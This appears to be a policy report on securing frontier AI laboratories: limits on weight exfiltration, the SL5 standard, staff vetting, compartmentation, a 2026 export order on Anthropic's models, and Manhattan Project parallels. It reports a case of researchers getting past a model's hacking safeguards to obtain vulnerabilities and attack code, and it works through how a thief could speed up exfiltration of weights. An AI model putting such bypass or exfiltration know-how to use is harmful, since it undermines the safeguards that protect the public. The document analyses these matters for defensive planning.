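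The model would be old by then. If the computing power needed to match it kept halving every eight months, the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a rival could train an equally good model with about one-seventeenth of the original amount. A thief would also have to hide among legitimate traffic, and using only a tenth of the daily allowance would stretch the theft to 10,000 days, or 27 years.

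A thief could shorten the theft to 500 days by compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. If five enclaves held the same model, a thief inside all of them could take a different fifth from each and finish in 200 days at one byte per weight. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues would themselves use encrypted drives for large transfers, so the laboratory would still need guards and rules about who may carry what.

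The limit assumes that the laboratory's useful output is much smaller than the model, which seems reasonable for people asking questions. A token takes roughly four bytes, so 1 gigabyte a day is about 250 million tokens. Shared among 400 researchers, that is 625,000 tokens each, or about 470,000 words, more than anyone could read in a day.

The assumption is much shakier for other uses:

- A thousand AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second all day, would produce about 17 gigabytes, which is 17 times the limit.
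- Interpretability recordings are larger still. Suppose that a model has 100 layers and that each holds 10,000 numbers for every token. At one byte per number, a researcher could take out the full record of only 1,000 tokens a day, or about 750 words of text.
- To train one model across several sites, computers have to exchange updates to the weights, and a full set of updates could be as large as the model. At 1 gigabyte a day, one exchange would take 1,000 days.

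Thiergart and colleagues would deal with much of this by doing more work inside the enclave. Programs there could remove the model's reasoning, combine results and send out only a summary. The strongest model could also write an experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out. For training across sites, they speculate that couriers could carry the updates on encrypted drives once a day, but acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules.

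### It does not stop a page

A training method may fit on one page, which is about 3,000 bytes of text. An outbound limit of 1 gigabyte a day allows more than 11,000 bytes a second, so the page would cross in about a quarter of a second. A training system of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, would cross in about three minutes. Making a single page take 1,000 days would require a limit of three bytes a day, which would make work at the laboratory impossible.

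A researcher can also carry a method home in memory, without using the network, so Nevo's claim doesn't settle the size of the core. In RAND's later study of methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, say that many techniques reach far beyond the research team because engineers and computer support staff need to know them to put them into practice. They add that methods used in the main training often need broad access so that researchers can implement and improve them.

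The 2026 study found 44 ways to steal methods. Most also work against weights, but six work only against methods, mainly because people can communicate a method. These six include watching a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside or inside the building, coaxing information out of an employee, and recruiting former employees. RAND's experts rated recruiting former employees as feasible even for the least capable class of attacker.

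The controls therefore restrict more people. At the highest level of protection for methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would end remote work on the protected methods, restrict researchers' travel and provide living quarters on site. A laboratory could impose such conditions on 20 custodians, but if they applied to everyone who knows an important training method, they might cover most of the research staff.

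A laboratory doesn't have to protect every method. Some lose their value within weeks because others find them independently or something better replaces them. Outsiders can also detect some methods in a released model. For example, the idea of a model that reasons at length before answering was hard to hide once people could use one. If a handful of methods account for most of the lead, the laboratory could restrict those and let the rest circulate. Identifying those few methods is difficult, because a trick that is minor in one experiment may matter a great deal in the next training run.

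### What the SL5 Standard would require

The SL5 Standard is the most detailed public attempt to specify the top level of protection. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that started work in March 2025, wrote it with engineers from the leading AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

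That may be too late for their intended use, a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a change of course, AI research will likely reach that point before anyone reaches SL5. The team has since begun building mock SL5 data centres with the companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

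Thiergart and colleagues divide the protections into five streams:

- Network security cuts the laboratory's SL5 network off from all outside networks. Weight Enclaves add a further barrier inside it, and two encryption devices from different suppliers protect any link between sites.
- Physical security puts every machine and terminal on that network in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to rules adapted from those for SCIFs. It has interlocking doors, shielding against electronic eavesdropping and no wireless devices.
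- Machine security protects the weights inside the chips, even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware.
- Personnel security sets the vetting, monitoring and obligations of staff according to what they can reach.
- Supply chain security covers the origin of hardware, as well as poisoned data and other material that could attack the models.

The personnel stream has five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Applicants at every level fill in a private version of SF-86, the government's clearance form, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The standard gives access rules mainly for the lowest and highest levels and leaves the exact boundaries between levels to a companion document.

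| Level | Access | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Background disclosure; new screening every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Above baseline | As SenL-1, with more frequent screening | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Higher again | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
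| SenL-4 | High, but needs an escort in Red Zones | Verified interviews with the person and with references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; may enter Red Zones without an escort | Interviews; the most intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months | Special custodian rules; restrictions after leaving the job |

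Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and at least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

These rules seem to conflict. Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. But the wider SL5 network, where researchers would run experiments without touching the weights, also has to be inside Red Zones. Anyone below SenL-5, including people at SenL-4, needs a continuous escort there. Read literally, the rules require an ordinary researcher on the network to either hold SenL-5 clearance or work all day beside someone who does.

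The wider boundary makes sense for methods, because the standard protects AI research and software as well as weights. A laboratory that cares only about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys can apply fewer of the standard's building rules, and Nevo's small core fits that narrower aim. If the laboratory wants to protect its methods too, many more researchers have to work inside the secure area, though sales staff and people working on lower-risk models can stay outside. As in Aschenbrenner's plan, staff in an uncleared annex could not query the protected models.

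Vetting is the main gap that may need the government. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private employer can investigate people well enough to find a spy sent by a major state, and they suggest classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. State laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff, and the standard leaves open how to screen people who are not American citizens to an equivalent level. A government laboratory would vet American staff more easily, but foreign researchers would still be a problem. Just Security reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum offers companies help with vetting, which might fill part of this gap without moving anyone into a government laboratory.

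The strongest network encryption devices, which the National Security Agency certifies, are also available only to the government and its contractors. In most cases, so is the Trusted Foundry programme for making chips securely. A company would have to certify its own secure buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether its certificate would mean much compared with the government's.

Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and that nobody is likely to build one without government support. He proposes a government-owned data centre, run in partnership with companies as the Energy Department's laboratories are, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would begin with small pilot sites that could run models but not carry out the main training. If a company discovered after training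 that a model was dangerous, it could move the model to one of these sites.

Even with government money, a laboratory of either kind would still have some gaps. Chips on sale today lack some of the protections, and their makers' security assumptions exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to press manufacturers early, because new security features take years to reach a finished chip. No one has a reliable way to detect poisoned data either.

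### What dividing the researchers would cost

Since so many people need some of the methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartments to limit how much any one person knows. At level 2 of their scale, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, as some AI companies already do to varying degrees. Level 3 adds formal compartments, with code names and separate nondisclosure agreements. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments' files. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

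Dividing researchers into closed groups reduces the number of pairs who can exchange ideas. Among 400 researchers there are 79,800 possible pairs (400 × 399 ÷ 2). Eight closed groups of 50 have 1,225 pairs each, or 9,800 in total, about 12 percent of the original number.

This exaggerates the loss where the work is modular, so that teams can work separately once they agree how the parts fit together. The people who filter data and the people who speed up serving may need little from each other beyond a file format and a few measurements. Most of the 70,000 lost pairs would never have talked. If each researcher regularly exchanged ideas with 20 colleagues, the laboratory would use only 4,000 pairs, fewer than the 9,800 that survive. A manager could draw the groups around many of the working relationships that already exist.

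Counting pairs understates the loss when ideas have to be combined. A new network layout may work only with a different data mix and a different training schedule, and the three people who know about these may be in three different compartments. Among 400 researchers there are about 10.6 million groups of three, but after the split only 156,800 of them, or 1.5 percent, are within a single compartment. People also often don't know in advance who has the missing piece, which makes it hard to decide who needs to know what. Researchers who can't compare notes may repeat one another's failed experiments, and counting pairs leaves out the computing power this wastes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on belonging to two compartments particularly hard for AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

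One remedy is to let one liaison from each group talk to everyone. The number of pairs of researchers allowed to talk would rise only from 12 to 16 percent of the original, but any researcher could reach any other through one intermediary. Each of the eight liaisons would then know the most important secrets of every group, so a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one of them. Liaisons could instead pass on results without explanations, such as a better setting or a finished component. This would protect the method better, but give colleagues less to build on.

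Compartments help by making leaks smaller. Suppose each of the 400 researchers has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year. If everyone knows the whole recipe, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is about 33 percent. With compartments, the chance of some leak is still about 33 percent, but most leaks would reveal only one group's methods.

The people who launch the main training run are the hardest to fit into this arrangement, because they have to combine the groups' methods. They could use some components without knowing how another group developed them, as long as everything worked. But when a run fails, they may have to look inside several components to find out why, and a laboratory that has spent months and a great deal of money on the run would want them to.

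## What happened when AI companies restricted their own researchers' access?

OpenAI chose to divide some of its researchers into closed projects. In June 2026, the American government barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models. These are the closest thing to a trial of a frontier AI laboratory with restricted internal access, but nobody appears to have published measurements of how either restriction affected research.

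### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI's system is called "information tenting". A tent is a project and the people who may know about it. The Financial Times described the system in 2025, and much of what outsiders know comes from articles that relay its report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could access only projects they had specific permission for. To protect model weights, the company kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection. It also hired security staff with military backgrounds.

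In July, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI let only people who had been "read into" a project see its material. Intelligence agencies use the same phrase for admitting someone to a compartment. The usual example is o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. According to the chip-design site Design & Reuse, people working on o1 had to confirm that a colleague also had access to the project before discussing it. They were also told not to talk about it in open parts of the office unless they were certain that everyone there had permission.

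The tent therefore covered conversation as well as files, which limits on network traffic cannot do. Each tent covered one project, so a researcher could be inside one and outside another, and two people at neighbouring desks might each know something they couldn't tell the other.

The evidence on whether the restrictions slowed work is anecdotal. *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, in City AM, reported that tenting separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Design & Reuse also mentioned friction among the staff. Both reports seem to draw on the Financial Times, so their agreement adds little evidence.

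OpenAI finished o1 inside a tent, so compartments of this kind don't prevent frontier work. But a company tends to put its best people and plenty of computing power into the project it most wants to hide, and such a project might move fast despite the tent. A fairer test would compare similar projects inside and outside tents, or count the experiments one team repeated because another couldn't share its results. OpenAI may have such figures, but none seem to be public.

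It is also hard to tell whether tents prevented leaks. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek's alleged distillation of ChatGPT. Tents would not have stopped the distillation, which needed only the public product's answers. They protect against employees who tell a competitor about a method before its release or take it to a new job. If outsiders can infer the method from the finished product, this protection mostly ends on the day of release.

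### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer blocks, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

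At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays New York Times reporting.

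Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order also covered its own foreign employees. It did not say, then or when the models returned, whether its American researchers had kept their access. If they had, Anthropic would have had a core restricted by nationality for those weeks, though only around its two newest models.

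Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This concern has little to do with employees stealing the models. The staff lost access because the order applied to every foreign person, regardless of job or employer.

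On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with a list of approved organisations and their own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to models for testing, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of the commitments it listed concerned vetting its own employees.

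### What the lost access cost

The reports from inside Anthropic mostly concern morale. NDTV quotes messages in which employees asked what to tell clients and whether anyone knew what to believe. Managers' explanations changed several times. Some employees first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security vulnerability. Nearly a week after the order, many still didn't know the reason for it. It's impossible to tell from a few angry or puzzled messages how common these feelings were, and part of the distress came from worry about the company's planned stock market listing.

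The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reported that by the weekend the most worried people were foreign-born engineers at other companies and the executives who employed them. They had some reason to worry, since officials had already considered such a ban for the whole industry. A source told CNN that the ban never reached a draft of the 2 June executive order (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Ten days after Trump signed that order, Anthropic was under something close to the ban that officials had dropped.

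Only guesswork exists about how the restriction affected the research itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, cites estimates that 30 to 70 percent of Anthropic's employees are foreign, and warns of lasting damage to research productivity if they stayed locked out. If each foreign employee worked 10 percent less productively for 18 days while relying on older models, Anthropic would have lost roughly half a day to a day and a quarter of the whole company's work (0.3 × 0.1 × 18 = 0.54, and 0.7 × 0.1 × 18 = 1.26). An outsider could not detect so small a loss. Over a full year under the same restriction, Anthropic would lose 3 to 7 percent of its work, or about 11 to 26 days.

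The 10 percent figure is illustrative, and the true share would vary widely by job. Staff who filter training data or run small experiments could mostly have carried on. Those who test, study or serve the two restricted models would have had to stop, or hand their work to American colleagues who might not know how to do it. Losing one such person can delay a whole team, which is not included in the calculation.

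The sudden order was probably more disruptive per day than a planned restriction would be, because Anthropic had no time to reassign work, document it or apply for licences. A laboratory that knew a year ahead which jobs would be inside the core could hire and train people for them, and could keep foreign researchers on projects they could finish.

The case understates the harm of a permanent access restriction in other ways too. Employees expected the company to get the order reversed, so few had reason to resign over it. A permanent restriction would affect who applies, who leaves and who gets promoted, and these effects take years to appear. The order also left foreign staff with access to Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, whereas in a government laboratory they might lose access to every model near the frontier.

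The order also divided people differently from a security clearance, which depends on an investigation of the individual and excludes some Americans. Lutnick's letter of 12 June excluded foreigners without individual investigation and did not exclude any Americans. It is therefore some evidence of the harm from losing foreign staff at short notice, but very little evidence of the harm from need-to-know rules among the people who remain.

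Lutnick's second letter is closer to what a tiered laboratory might do. It based access on whether the government had approved a person's employer, and it included the employer's foreign staff. On the same day, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another developer released its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Approving an organisation is much quicker than investigating every employee, but it makes the employer responsible for keeping out the wrong people, and a foreign intelligence service could look for the approved organisation with the weakest checks. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved employers at any time, which would make it hard to plan a long project around such access.

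### How using a model became an export

The June order could apply to employees in California because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. Defence contractors, chip makers, aircraft firms and research universities have worked under it for decades.

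Lutnick stretched it in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. He may have treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, when a January 2025 rule had covered only model weights. He also treated remote use of a model as a release. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

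His legal grounds also seem narrower than the order. He relied on a law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on items that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence services a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using such grounds to cover every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department has since lifted the controls, so the courts may never decide the question.

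For a government laboratory, the outcome would matter more in the annex than in the core. Officials could classify the core's weights and methods, and the rules on classified information would then keep out almost all foreigners even without export law. The annex would hold unclassified work, but some unclassified technology is export-controlled, and the deemed-export rule would apply to foreign researchers there.

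The dispute over remote use also affects whether annex staff could query a core model. Just Security argues that some outputs of frontier models can count as controlled technology, so the laboratory would have to consider whether particular answers were controlled. Under Lutnick's broader theory, the laboratory would need a licence before a foreign researcher used the model at all, even if the answers were harmless. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading could also require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain a company's AI systems.

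Such a rule would be easy to break by accident. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether any internal tool or automated agent was passing requests to the restricted models. A foreign employee who never logged in to Fable 5 might still reach it through a coding tool that automatically chose the newest model. An annex that shares software with the core would need the same check, repeated whenever either side changed its tools.

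### Technology control plans

Companies in other industries manage the deemed-export rule with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing which staff may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular self-evaluation. A good plan leaves most employees free to do their jobs and isolates the few cases that need a licence. Just Security recommends a plan for every frontier AI company whose foreign staff might access controlled information.

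An aircraft firm can log who opened a controlled drawing, but a language model can write controlled information that was never in any file, in reply to a question nobody anticipated. A Just Security article therefore recommends that AI laboratories log what staff ask their internal models and what the models answer. The logs would discourage misuse, help managers catch it, and give the company a record if it had to report a violation. They would also gather the most dangerous answers in one place, so the laboratory would have to guard the logs about as closely as the models.

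For the screening of staff, Just Security's graded scheme takes much of its detail from existing government rules, as the table shows.

| Work | Screening | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Most jobs | Status and list screening | Legal status, and whether the person is on a government list |
| Querying unreleased models; testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking abilities | Review of "substantive contacts", as in the rules on arms exports | Regular travel to certain countries; continuing contact with their agents or citizens; business or financial ties; other signs that technology might be passed on |
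| Moving raw weights; disabling safeguards | Guidelines adapted from those for government clearances, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting | Foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other factors |

The middle row may cover many more people than it appears to. Just Security expects most employees to need only the lightest check. That may be true of a whole company, with its sales, legal and office staff, but it is doubtful for researchers. Nearly every stage of model development involves staff querying a model, often an unreleased one. A laboratory that let its engineers use its best internal model for coding would have to put nearly all of them through the second level of screening.

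The three levels also have no obvious place for someone who knows the training recipe but never touches the weights. Such a person could do more lasting harm than someone who only tests a model, and could do it without a computer. Just Security counts access to source code as sensitive, so the highest level could probably include the people who know the most valuable methods, but it would then no longer be limited to a few people.

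### Chinese nationals

Screening can't settle every case, because some technology needs an export licence however trustworthy the person is. Commerce Department rules let companies release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but they have no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. Just Security, citing MacroPolo, reports that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

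A company that wanted to give a Chinese researcher controlled technology would have to apply for a licence for that person alone. The application would include a résumé, which officials would check for signs that the technology might reach someone else. Officials could approve the application on condition that the company followed its technology control plan. The researcher would have to stay away from the controlled work until the licence was approved.

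The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology, are stricter than the civilian rules, and officials have a standing policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals under them. A laboratory often can't tell in advance which set of rules a model's answer will fall under. Just Security proposes keeping Chinese nationals out of work that tries to draw weapons information from a model, such as some biological and chemical tests, while letting them use models for other purposes. This seems practical because relatively few people run such tests, but it depends on the laboratory's filters and logs to catch weapons information that turns up unexpectedly in other work.

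Just Security says that a person's contacts and conduct should decide the outcome wherever the law allows it. Even then, a review of contacts would burden Chinese researchers much more than others. A researcher from China who phones a parent there every week has continuing contact with a Chinese citizen, and one who goes home every year travels there regularly. Many American citizens with Chinese relatives would have similar records. A careful reviewer could distinguish ordinary family ties from a connection to a state agency, but an anxious company might refuse anyone with a complicated file, which would amount to an unwritten ban on Chinese researchers.

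Such a ban could also help China. Beijing recruits abroad through programmes such as Qiming and has courted leading researchers with no ties to the country. A Chinese researcher whom an American laboratory turned away would have an obvious alternative employer, and might take the laboratory's methods there in memory. Tents and technology control plans cannot prevent this once someone has learned the methods, so it is safer to decide on a person's access before hiring them than to withdraw it later.

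### Help with vetting

Companies are badly placed to make these judgements alone. Most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to look into a person's background. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

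The vetting help promised in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before Lutnick's first letter, could partly solve the problem. Just Security suggests that the agencies could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation about a person's access. Congress could also override the state rules for a short list of sensitive AI jobs.

An employee might lose a career because of an agency's recommendation based on evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen. Companies would have little reason to overrule such advice, since they would take the blame if it turned out to be right. Figures on how many people the agencies advised against and how often they reversed that advice would show how serious this danger is, but agencies might be unwilling to publish them.

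### An access framework that outsiders can't read

The 2 June executive order called for a formal process to assess models' hacking abilities, with an August deadline. Tucker (2026) reported on 7 August in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were still confidential. The access framework that followed was still unpublished in October, and Conner listed who had seen it as an open question. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it restricts foreign employees, or whether a company may keep them on a covered model after vetting them.

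Just Security wants the government to publish a clear rule, so that companies don't have to guess the policy from letters sent to one of them. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could do part of this through an existing holding category in its export rules. Once officials had identified the technical features that concern them, they could list them there, and developers would know before training a model whether it was likely to need a licence. A company could then use the training period to apply for its foreign researchers' licences and arrange for others to cover their work, which Anthropic had no chance to do in 90 minutes on a Friday evening.

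## Did compartmentation slow the Manhattan Project?

Compartmentation probably slowed the Manhattan Project in places, but nobody has measured by how much. The project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, tested one in July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves took charge. Groves told most of the staff very little, and there was no second project with looser rules for comparison. Most of the evidence that his rules slowed the work comes from scientists who disliked them.

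### What Groves let people know

Groves divided the work among distant sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can explode, from the common form. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. A laboratory in Chicago worked on reactor design, and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb itself.

According to the Nuclear Museum's online history of the project, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and Groves alone knew about the whole project. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), Groves wrote that he wanted people to understand their own share of the work thoroughly, but "nothing more". People usually remember the second half of that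 rule, but the first half matters too, because in some of the best-known stories told against Groves, people didn't understand even their own jobs.

Groves wanted the rule because it limited what a spy or a careless talker could reveal. He also thought people worked better if they minded their own business, an attitude the museum sums up as "Stick to your knitting!"

He was also strict about publication. According to Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source of knowledge* (2025), he held that the project should publish nothing that gave away vital information or drew attention to any part of the work, and should keep such matters out of any periodical that an enemy agent or a knowledgeable foreigner might read. He worried that a foreign intelligence service would assemble the secret from harmless-looking pieces. The annex of an AI laboratory would have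 the same problem, since a reviewer who approves its papers one at a time may miss what 50 of them reveal together.

Groves left one way around compartmentation. Anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day was supposed to telephone him directly. A call could help with a late delivery, but a worker who knew only one part of the project often couldn't tell what would delay the rest.

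### The exception at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that his scientists had to talk to each other to solve hard problems. He set up a weekly colloquium where they could hear about work across the laboratory. According to a history of the project by OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, Groves complained that the meetings covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientists, who wore white badges, and keeping out technicians.

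Groves made only a limited concession. He still barred discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago or Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed this information. Its bomb designers presumably had to know how much uranium would arrive and when.

Los Alamos also restricted access to documents inside the laboratory. Group leaders could grant a person access to particular information, and division leaders could give any properly cleared person general access with a written recommendation. The library kept a list of who could see what. Los Alamos therefore had tiers, but a scientist's own managers decided on access and could do so quickly.

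Staff paid for this freedom by living in isolation. Richard Feynman was then a physicist in his twenties and led a small group in the theoretical division. Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave in 1975, recalled that staff had to leave their letters unsealed so that censors could read them, an arrangement that was officially voluntary. The laboratory and its town sat behind fences on a remote mesa. (Los Alamos today has open and closed areas.)

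Feynman's best example of what open talk could achieve comes from before he moved to Los Alamos. His boss at Princeton sent him to Chicago to visit each group and learn its problem well enough to start work on it. One group had been stuck for three months. Feynman suggested a different method, and they solved the problem in half an hour. He admitted that he was lucky, and people tend to remember the visits that worked. But a visitor from another group can only make such a suggestion if he is given access to the work, and that access left Feynman knowing a great deal about the whole bomb by the end of the trip.

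### Feynman's computing group

Feynman's most famous story about secrecy concerns a group at Los Alamos that used IBM punch-card machines to simulate the bomb's explosion. Operators carried decks of cards between machines that added, multiplied and sorted, and each trip around the room advanced the simulation by one small step. The Army had picked many of the operators from high schools for their engineering ability but had not told them what the numbers were for.

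By Feynman's account, the group had finished three problems in nine months when he took over. He thought the operators needed to know what their work was for, and Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for him to tell them. After his lecture they invented better methods, worked at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

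Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, broadly confirms the numbers. The group went from less than one problem a month to 12 between April and July 1945, which is also three a month. But the lecture was one of several changes:

- Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system, had become absorbed in playing with the machines and was neglecting his staff. He moved to another group in January 1945, and Feynman replaced him.
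- The operators started running up to three problems at once, using cards of different colours, so that machines no longer stood idle. Archer calls this a major part of the speedup.
- Faster machines, which could multiply three numbers together or divide, had come into use in November 1944.
- The group finished no problems at all in March 1945, which was probably when Feynman gave the lecture, so almost any later month would look good by comparison.

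If each problem took as long as before, running three at once would make the group three times as fast, leaving another factor of three to explain. The lecture may also have contributed to the parallel runs, because the operators found these improvements after they learned what the work was for. But they could have noticed idle machines without knowing about the bomb.

A less famous part of the story is better evidence for telling people more. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had to finish one problem in about a month. Operators used to go back and repeat the work when they found an error. They now noticed that an error on one card affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, then spread slowly. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error, which went through the machines faster than the full deck of 50, and used it to correct the full deck without stopping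 the run. To think of this, they had to understand how the calculation worked.

Groves's own rule called for that much understanding. Feynman's story is therefore strong evidence against giving people meaningless tasks, but weak evidence that the operators needed to know about Oak Ridge or plutonium. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by having people write training tasks without telling them what ability the model is supposed to learn.

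The same group also had one of the few measurable delays. Because Los Alamos was secret, IBM didn't know where its machines were going and couldn't send anyone to install them. IBM named its best repairman, who had been drafted, and the Army assigned him to Los Alamos, but he arrived three days after they did. By then, Feynman, Frankel and a colleague had started to assemble the machines themselves.

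### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Feynman's other story is more about danger than delay. Workers at Oak Ridge were struggling to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and Los Alamos kept sending them instructions that didn't help. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going there. The Army objected because it wanted to keep all information about the bomb in one place, but eventually let him go. At the plant he saw people wheeling around a large bottle of uranium dissolved in water, and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium in the same way.

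The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never have that much in one place. The Army did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going, and that slow neutrons are much more effective. Feynman estimated that a reaction in water takes less than a tenth, perhaps a hundredth, as much uranium. Such a reaction would not level a city, but its radiation could kill everyone nearby.

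Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the plant safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its workers were told how neutrons behaved. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up small groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the plant.

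Feynman told this story 30 years later, to an audience that enjoyed jokes about the Army, and he is its hero. The National Park Service confirms that he went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety, but it does not confirm the details. His central point is plausible even if he improved the dialogue. Those who knew where the boxes were had never heard of slow neutrons, and the people who understood neutrons had never seen the plant. With only half the information, a safety officer had reached a conclusion that looked sensible but could have killed people.

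Feynman does not claim that this cost the project time. If anything, the redesign shows that the secrecy restrictions could be lifted quickly once a senior person asked. But nobody at Oak Ridge knew there was a question to ask, and Segrè came for a different reason.

### Szilard's claim of delay

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, made the most serious accusation. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office, he complained that officials had banned free discussion between uranium groups from the autumn of 1940. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying nuclear reactions and Harold Urey was studying how to separate the two forms of uranium, but the ban left the two groups with too little contact. As a result, Szilard wrote, they did not realise that separated uranium could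 make a small bomb, although they had already made the necessary measurements. The American government learned this from Britain in the middle of 1941. Szilard said the British physicists had seen it because they could talk to each other freely.

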